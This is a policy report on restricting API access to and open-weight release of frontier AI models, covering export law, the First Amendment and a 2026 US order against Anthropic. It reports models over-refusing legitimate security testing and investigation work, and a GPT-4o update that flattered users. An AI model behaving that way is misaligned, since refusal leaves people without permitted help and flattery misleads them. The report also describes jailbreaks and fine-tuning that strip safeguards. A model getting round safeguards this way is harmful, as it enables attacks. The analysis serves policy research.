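# Restricting API access and open-weight release of frontier AI models: the options, the legal powers and the constitutional limits

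## Hosted models, downloadable weights and the legal terms

A trained AI model is a set of files. Most of their size comes from the weights, the numbers that training produces. The model's architecture determines how the weights turn a user's text into an answer. Anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, reach the public in two main ways. A developer can host the model, keeping the weights on servers that it or a cloud provider controls and answering requests from there. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call these published models "open source", but most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "open-weight" instead.

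A government that wants to limit who uses a frontier model can restrict access to a hosted service or restrict publication of the model's weights. The United States restricted access in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two hosted models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

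### A request to a hosted model

When a programmer's software uses a hosted model to find a bug, it sends the code and the question through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another), along with a key that identifies the customer's account. A server checks the key, and automated filters may scan the text for signs of misuse. The model then computes an answer, which more filters may scan before the server sends it back. The programmer receives only text, and the model's weights remain on the server.

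The host can see the whole exchange as it happens, but what it can review later depends on what it stored, which varies by company. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts (users' requests) and responses for up to 30 days, according to its *Your data*. Anthropic stores no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days of retention, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that this is because some misuse shows up only across many requests.

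Customers with sensitive data often want zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses once it has answered. Filters still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can read it afterwards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a partial solution in which automated systems compare related exchanges and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. Anyone drafting an order that relies on a host to report past misuse has to account for these arrangements, because for some customers the host will have no exchanges to hand over.

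Stopping the use of a hosted model is easier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do, including monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The host does this on its own systems, so it doesn't need users to cooperate, and it can refuse a key or take a model out of service in minutes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Excluding some users while keeping others is slower, because the host has to know who they are. Users also keep any answers they have already received.

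### A download of published weights

On 5 November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI posted the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Until then, Moonshot could have decided to withhold them. After the upload, Hugging Face also held a copy and could count downloads or take the page down. Once someone copies the files to their own servers, prompts travel only between machines that the downloader controls, so only the downloader can log the prompts or switch off that copy.

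Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even compressed to half a byte each, they need about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single consumer graphics card can hold, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Misuse of the largest models is therefore mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Everyone else will mostly use these models through a company that hosts them. Like any other host, that company has logs and can shut the model off, and a government can give it orders, but those orders affect only that company's copy.

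When someone runs an open-weight model on their own servers, no outsider can monitor or refuse their requests. Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in to its own systems in July 2026 shows the practical effect. Its staff first sent the attack logs to hosted frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), none of the attacker's data, nor any of the credentials in it, left the company. An attacker running the same model would have had the same privacy, and no provider could have refused the attacker's requests.

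### Why nobody can recall the files

Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o update with the release of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could reverse the update, but it cannot undo the release.

Microsoft has twice tried to withdraw a model after releasing it. In 2024 its researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded and reposted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. In 2025 Microsoft released a text-to-speech model that could imitate voices, found people using it in ways it had not intended, and withdrew the code after eleven days, according to the notice in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). A user had uploaded a copy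 of the larger version the day before the withdrawal. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a public mirror, still offers that copy, and its maintainers argue that the permissive terms under which Microsoft first released the weights still apply.

Taking down the official page makes a model harder to find, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Removal might be more effective for a 1.4-terabyte file than for the 18-gigabyte voice model, since fewer people will have copied the larger file in the first hours. But distribution can resume from a single surviving copy.

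Developers and governments therefore have to apply any controls on an open-weight model before its weights are published. Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The evidence that such filtering works is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons risks, and another in which it failed. External filters shipped with the weights offer little protection because users can turn them off. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can also remove safeguards inside the model. Casper and colleagues think developers can at most make those safeguards laborious to remove.

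### How a hosted model leaks

A host controls a model's weights only until someone steals them. A thief who copies the files is in the same position as someone who downloaded openly released weights, and the host cannot shut off that copy.

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models that are cheaper to run, but outsiders can do it too if they can ask enough questions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers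 went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Anthropic made the attribution itself, based on network addresses, account metadata and in some cases other companies' observations, and it argued for export controls in the same post. There is no doubt, though, that distillation works. Shutting off the original model afterwards does not affect the copy, and if the copying developer publishes its weights, anyone can download abilities that the original developer offered only through an API.

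### Arrangements in between

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum from internal use to full publication, with a boundary where the weights leave the developer's control. Several common arrangements are close to that boundary.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
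| Internal use only | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hosted by the developer | Developer | Developer, within its storage rules | Developer |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Host | Host, which also sees the training examples | Host |
| Hosted by a third-party cloud | Developer and cloud provider | Often the cloud provider alone | Cloud provider directly; developer through its contract |
| Weights shared under contract | Developer and each recipient | Recipient | Recipient directly; developer by enforcing the contract |
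| Published weights | Anyone | Whoever runs that copy | Whoever runs that copy |

Orders restricting access are easiest to get wrong when a third-party cloud hosts the model, because an order that names only the developer may miss the company that can see the customers and cut them off. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. It copies each model into accounts that its own staff run, and the developer cannot access those accounts or the logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. When a Bedrock customer uses Anthropic's Fable models, AWS stores the prompts for up to 30 days and may review them, and Anthropic never receives them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS can also suspend a customer's access to any model, under the terms in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. But Anthropic handles the data itself for another product,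 Claude Platform on AWS, so a drafter cannot tell from a product's brand which company an order needs to name.

With fine-tuning access, customers can adjust a model to their needs while the host keeps the weights and can still cut off access. The adjusted model may behave differently from the one the developer tested. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have tampered with models through fine-tuning APIs.

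Sharing weights under contract goes further than giving limited access to a hosted model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) considers letting only verified researchers download the weights. The contract lets the developer sue a recipient who breaches it, but if one recipient leaks the files, the model becomes as public as one released openly. Anthropic's approved partners, by contrast, use its Mythos models through hosted access and never hold the weights.

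A government can restrict a developer's internal use of a model, though such use may not look like a release. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

### The legal terms

A licence here means a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, unlike the "MIT licence" on a piece of software, which is a private permission from the copyright holder. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call licensing for frontier models "approval regulation" and compare it with the certification of aircraft and the approval of new drugs. A developer would have to show an agency that a model is safe before the agency allowed the developer to train it, publish its weights or open an API.

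The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover technical information as well as goods. They also cover some disclosures that never cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a foreign citizen, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed letter", without the public consultation that new rules normally need. Posting weights where foreigners can download them fits the ordinary idea of an export, sending something abroad, fairly well. When a server in the United States answers a foreigner's question, the weights stay where they are, so the idea fits badly, and Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that the regulations cover this.

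A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust prior restraints because the public never hears what the government stopped. Mark and Scher separate "classic" prior restraints, such as an order not to publish particular research, from "administrative" ones, such as a licensing scheme with procedural safeguards. Courts presume that a classic restraint is unconstitutional, and the government can overcome that presumption only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat limits on API access and the release of weights as administrative restraints and review them more leniently.

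The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts test laws that burden speech at two main levels. Strict scrutiny applies mostly to laws that target speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that have another aim but also burden speech. The government must show that the law serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing models that criticise the government would face strict scrutiny. If the ban instead covered models that can break into computer networks, the government would argue for intermediate scrutiny, saying that it was regulating what the model does, and the developer would argue for strict scrutiny. If a court decided that weights are not speech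 at all, neither test would apply.

Due process guarantees people and companies that the government will not take their liberty or property without fair procedure. It usually requires notice of what the government intends and why, and a chance to answer before someone impartial, though in an emergency the hearing can sometimes come after the action. Mark and Scher discuss it under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states; the Fifth Amendment binds the federal government in nearly the same words. They consider the risk to a licensing scheme negligible, so long as the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and from when. That judgment is about developers who apply before release. A company has a stronger due process claim if the government switches off its model while customers are paying for it.

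### Power, constitutionality and procedure

When debating restrictions on AI models, people often treat three separate questions as one. Suppose BIS orders a developer to stop serving a model to anyone abroad.

BIS can do only what Congress has authorised it to do, so its power here depends on the wording of a statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require especially clear wording before they let an agency decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing regime for frontier models would need a new act of Congress.

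Even if Congress has expressly authorised the order, the order may still violate the Constitution's protection of freedom of speech.

A court can still strike down a constitutional order made under a clear statute if the procedure was unfair, for example because the agency gave no reasons or gave the company no chance to reply.

These are worth keeping apart because their remedies differ. Congress can supply a missing power by passing a law. An ordinary law can't cure a breach of the First Amendment, so the government has to narrow the restriction or drop it. After a procedural failure, the agency can often follow the proper steps and reach the same decision again, so a developer that wins on procedure alone may delay the restriction by only a few months.

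In practice, critics mix different kinds of objection. Anthropic objected to the procedure in June, protesting that the letter contained no details of the security concern, but agreed in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Rozenshtein's doubt about whether remote use is an export concerns the government's legal power, and neither objection is about free speech.

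The questions overlap in places. Due process is a constitutional right, so "constitutionality" here means the limits on what the government may restrict, whatever procedure it follows. Procedure also matters to free speech. Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to survive a First Amendment challenge partly because it would give safeguards to developers whose applications fail.

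## Choosing which kind of access to restrict

Before a government looks for a legal power, it has to decide what it wants to stop and how much lawful use it will give up to do so. It has eight main options, ordered roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Restriction | What it stops | What it misses | Who carries it out | Cost to lawful users and defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | Anonymous accounts; banned users signing up again | Resellers, false identities, attackers with clean records | Host or cloud company | Less privacy, delay, exclusion of people without the right documents |
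| Limits on particular capabilities | Requests that filters recognise as dangerous | Dangerous work split into harmless-looking requests | Host | Refusals of legitimate security and biology work |
| Limits by country or nationality | Direct sales to the excluded group | Resellers; attackers from permitted countries | Host, which needs proof of location or citizenship | Foreign customers, employees and allied defenders lose access |
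| Staged release to vetted users | Use by anyone outside the chosen group | Leaks from inside the group; rival models | Developer, perhaps with government approval of each user | Small organisations usually wait longest |
| Pre-release testing | Nothing by itself | Abilities that testers fail to draw out or that users add later | Government or outside testers, with the developer's help | Days or weeks of delay |
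| Licence to deploy | Releases that the agency has not approved | Foreign developers; stolen weights | A licensing agency | Longer delay, and paperwork that large firms can afford more easily |
| Suspension after release | Further use of a hosted model | Downloaded copies; answers users already have | Host, on the government's order | Working products break, often without warning |
| Ban on publishing weights | Lawful publication in that country | Foreign releases, earlier releases, theft, distillation | Developers and download platforms | Loss of private hosting, research access and independence from a provider |

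The order from mild to severe is only rough, because a mild rule becomes severe when nobody can carry it out. For example, the nationality limit of June 2026 ended as a suspension for everyone.

Governments can also combine these options. Restricting one ability burdens lawful users less than restricting a whole model, especially if customers can have the limit lifted by proving their identity. Anthropic already sells one model in two forms, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The public version, Fable 5.1, declines high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to other Claude models. The version for vetted defenders and researchers, Mythos 5.1, has looser safeguards.

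This works only as well as the filters do. The safety group Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", ways of getting past a model's safeguards, in hosted models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Strict filters can also block legitimate work. When the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused so many tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. Hugging Face's investigators ran into the same problem in July.

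For open weights, a government can use only measures that apply before publication. Testing is the least restrictive of these, and there is often time for it between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which left officials four days to act on the results before that deadline. In 41 attempts to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models averaged 20 successes. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the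 best US models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

A test can stop a release only if someone has decided in advance what each result will lead to. Tse and colleagues propose three outcomes: full release, a restricted or staged release, or no release until a new evaluation. Because users will modify the model, the proposal asks developers to remove the safeguards themselves before judging how dangerous it is. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, is one of the two organisations behind the proposal, so at least one company that would have to follow such rules thinks they are workable.

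A licence makes release depend on the result, but the drafter has to decide which changes to a model require a new licence. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model uses the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected during later training. The model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploit writing. A licence requirement that covered only new base models would not have applied to it.

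### Vetted access to Mythos Preview

The best-known staged release was voluntary. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for public release. It gave nearly 50 partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing and later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic also published a 244-page account of what the model could do, the first time it had published one without putting the model on sale.

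Cloud companies helped to control access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an allow-list of organisations, with priority for companies critical to the internet and for maintainers of open-source software. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage and pledged another $4 million to groups working on open-source security. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access.

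Epoch AI, an independent research institute, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. An outside assessment is useful here because a developer might call a model too dangerous to sell as marketing. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers could have found some of the same flaws. The partners' discoveries protect users only after someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes.

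Vetting restricts access only to the extent that it is enforced. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* links to a report that unauthorised users reached the model anyway. Whoever draws up the list also decides which defenders get a head start. A hospital or a small software company could lose a lot in an attack but is unlikely to be among the first 50 names.

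Staging can also work for open weights, but only before they are published. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Z.ai then published the weights. Anthropic still limits access to newer Mythos models, which it can do because it never released their weights.

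### The marginal-risk test

A dangerous ability is a weak reason to restrict a model if everyone can already get that ability elsewhere. The marginal-risk test measures how much a release adds to what people can already do. It entered US policy through a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA defined marginal risks as those unique to models with widely available weights, relative to existing technologies, including closed models. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting weights, monitoring them or promoting openness, and advised against restriction but left it available for later. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA wanted the government to track how long open models took to match closed ones,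 develop benchmarks that could trigger action, and keep enough experts to judge the evidence.

To apply the test, an agency estimates what a capable attacker could do with the weights after removing the safeguards, then subtracts what the same attacker could do without the weights. A low result can mislead, because it may only mean that much of the risk already exists. This happened when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so on this measure the release added little risk. But the best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

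Whether GLM-5.3 added new capability in August depends on the baseline. Mythos Preview could already build complete exploits in April, so GLM-5.3 added nothing new compared with the best model in existence. But an ordinary criminal could not use Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 added a great deal compared with the models that criminal could get. The second baseline is better because the test is about what attackers can do. Tse and colleagues instead scale their precautions to how a release compares with the best closed models, which understates the risk whenever those models are behind vetting or strong filters.

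Another weakness of the test, which Tse and colleagues acknowledge, is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five successive releases each add 10% to what attackers can do, each may look acceptable even though together they add 61%. An agency can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a baseline from a fixed date.

### How far open models trail

NTIA wanted the government to measure the lag between closed and open models, and several organisations now do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's estimates since 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the lag in hacking ability, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) updates it. CAISI (2026) tests the main Chinese models one at a time.

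| Measured by | Date | What was compared | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
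| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | 4 to 5 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier vary partly because they test different tasks. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that by the start of July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as that model at spotting software flaws. But carrying out a long attack is harder than spotting a flaw, and in AISI's simulated corporate network GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. DeepSeek, according to Gordon, put its own model three to six months behind the frontier, while CAISI put it eight months behind.

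An average lag is also a poor guide to how long open models will take to match the next jump. AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By November Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. For planning, a lag of four to seven months is a reasonable assumption for hacking. AISI's findings cover only hacking, so a government worried about biological weapons would need separate measurements.

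Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### How well safeguards survive a download

The lag matters more because open models come with weaker safeguards, and users can remove even those. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is not neutral, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open models.

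Training models to refuse more reliably would not solve the problem, because fine-tuning can still undo that training. Some common tests also make safeguards look more durable than they are, as Tse and colleagues report.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, because users can't switch back on what the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing information themselves. Moonshot filtered hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but AISI still found the model about as capable as Mythos 5. The filter may have missed the material that mattered, or general programming skill may have made up for what was removed. Either way, a regulator should not accept filtering as proof of safety without testing the finished model.

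### The arguments over open weights

Supporters of open weights value the control they give: a company can run the model privately, adapt it and keep using it for years without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, which an API doesn't give them, and AISI's safety researchers use open models for this. Small companies can build products without paying to train a frontier model, and communities can adapt an open model to languages that large developers neglect.

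Much of the industry opposes broad restrictions on open-weight models. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed a July letter against premature restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that a software trade group pressed lawmakers in December to preserve access, citing lower costs. These groups have an obvious interest in cheap models. Anthropic's position is more telling because it sells hosted models and might gain from a blanket ban. It nevertheless joined the chipmaker Nvidia in opposing one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), though that doesn't rule out support for a narrower ban.

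The case for caution is that a government can lift a mistaken delay but cannot reverse a mistaken open-weight release. This favours waiting when a model might cause very large harm and more testing could settle whether it would. The case for waiting is much weaker when a foreign developer is about to publish an equivalent model, or when defenders need the model now.

The main disagreement is over whether defenders gain more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks that is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. There is evidence for both views. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, which defenders can fix. But users aren't protected until the fix reaches them. *AI can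 turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out an attack on the Firefox browser from a published fix before users received the update, for about $1,000.

Open weights probably help organisations like Hugging Face, which have skilled staff and their own servers, and leave slower organisations more exposed. Giving defenders a head start before publishing the weights is a sensible compromise, but two weeks is too short for most hospitals.

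### Whether restrictions push users to foreign models

Critics of the June order argued that restricting American models would drive customers to Chinese ones. The figure they cite most comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. But the order came on 12 June, near the end of that period. Gordon reported that Chinese companies already held the top four places on OpenRouter that week. In March, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) had described worldwide growth in the use of Chinese models and attributed it to free weights and low prices.

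Price explains much of the appeal of models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50, about fourteen times as much. Fortune (2026) reported that when the information company Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, its technology chief talked about cost and specialisation.

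The order does seem to have made some customers more cautious. Software developers told The Information that they felt burned by building on Fable 5 and then losing it, and the founder of a music start-up told the news agency AFP that the shutdown made him see open models as an alternative. This is good evidence of a change in attitudes, but nobody has measured how many customers switched because of the order. That would require comparing Fable 5's former customers with similar companies that had never used it, before and after 12 June. OpenRouter's figures also leave out customers who buy directly from the companies that develop the models.

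The claim is more convincing when the foreign model is a close substitute. Someone summarising contracts can switch to Qwen in a week, but in June a security team that had lost access to Mythos 5 could not find an open model that wrote exploits as well. This problem would affect a US ban on publishing weights more directly, because Chinese developers already publish the strongest open models. American researchers and companies would get more of their open weights from China.

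### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose a US developer has a new model that can find and exploit serious software flaws, and open models trail it by six months. If the government limits the model to vetted defenders from the first day, attackers have to wait about six months for an open model of similar ability. Keeping the restriction for two years would not make them wait any longer.

Defenders can't use all 26 weeks. If vetting takes 4 weeks and a fix takes 8 weeks to write, test and reach users, only flaws found between week 4 and week 18 will be fixed in time, which leaves 14 weeks of useful searching. If defenders find 500 serious flaws a week in that period, they fix 7,000 before the open model arrives. These figures are invented, apart from the range of lags, but they show how sensitive the result is.

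| Lag | Weeks until an open model catches up | Weeks of useful searching | Flaws fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 17 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 6 months | 26 | 14 | 7,000 |
| 8 months | 35 | 23 | 11,500 |

Cutting the lag from six months to four reduces the number of flaws fixed by almost two thirds, because vetting and repairs take just as long as before. Faster repairs therefore help as much as a longer restriction. About 20 weeks actually passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, which on the same assumptions gave defenders 8 useful weeks.

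The benefit of a restriction also depends on how the developer would otherwise have released the model. If the developer would have sold it with filters that stopped most attackers from using it for hacking, the restriction delays only the attackers who could bypass those filters. If the government acts two months after launch, those attackers have already had two months of access.

Defenders keep an advantage after the open model arrives if they can use the next closed one. Research described by The Decoder found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert, has been doubling every 5.7 months. Open models trailed closed ones by about the same period. If both trends continue, defenders who are vetted for each new closed model will have tools that can complete tasks about twice as long as those attackers can complete with open models.

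A domestic ban on publishing weights usually gains less time, because it delays open access to a given level of capability only until a foreign developer publishes a comparable model. If an American company is ready to publish weights one month before a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model, stopping the American release delays that access by one month.

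## Restricting a hosted model through export law

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent the company a letter requiring it, until further notice, to get a Commerce Department licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

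The order covered taking the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a "foreign person" inside the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a green-card holder could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but a German student on a visa could not. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign persons, so it switched off both models for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

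### Two accounts of the danger

The government's account comes mostly from officials' later statements. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had shown a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a last resort. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks compared what the bypass unlocked to a working cyber weapon. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

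Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It said the flaws found through the bypass were minor and already known, and that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. According to the company, outside testers and government bodies had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

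Anthropic and the administration agree that someone got past a safeguard but disagree about how much that person gained. Outsiders can't settle the matter because neither side has published the demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking ability. Hacking ability alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the order, though officials may have thought that Fable 5's safeguards were the particular problem.

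### The lawsuit and the withdrawal

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act. IEEPA lets the President restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, and the Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Anthropic did not join the suit.

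On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, and his second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed under the original order and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

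Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He said Commerce could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

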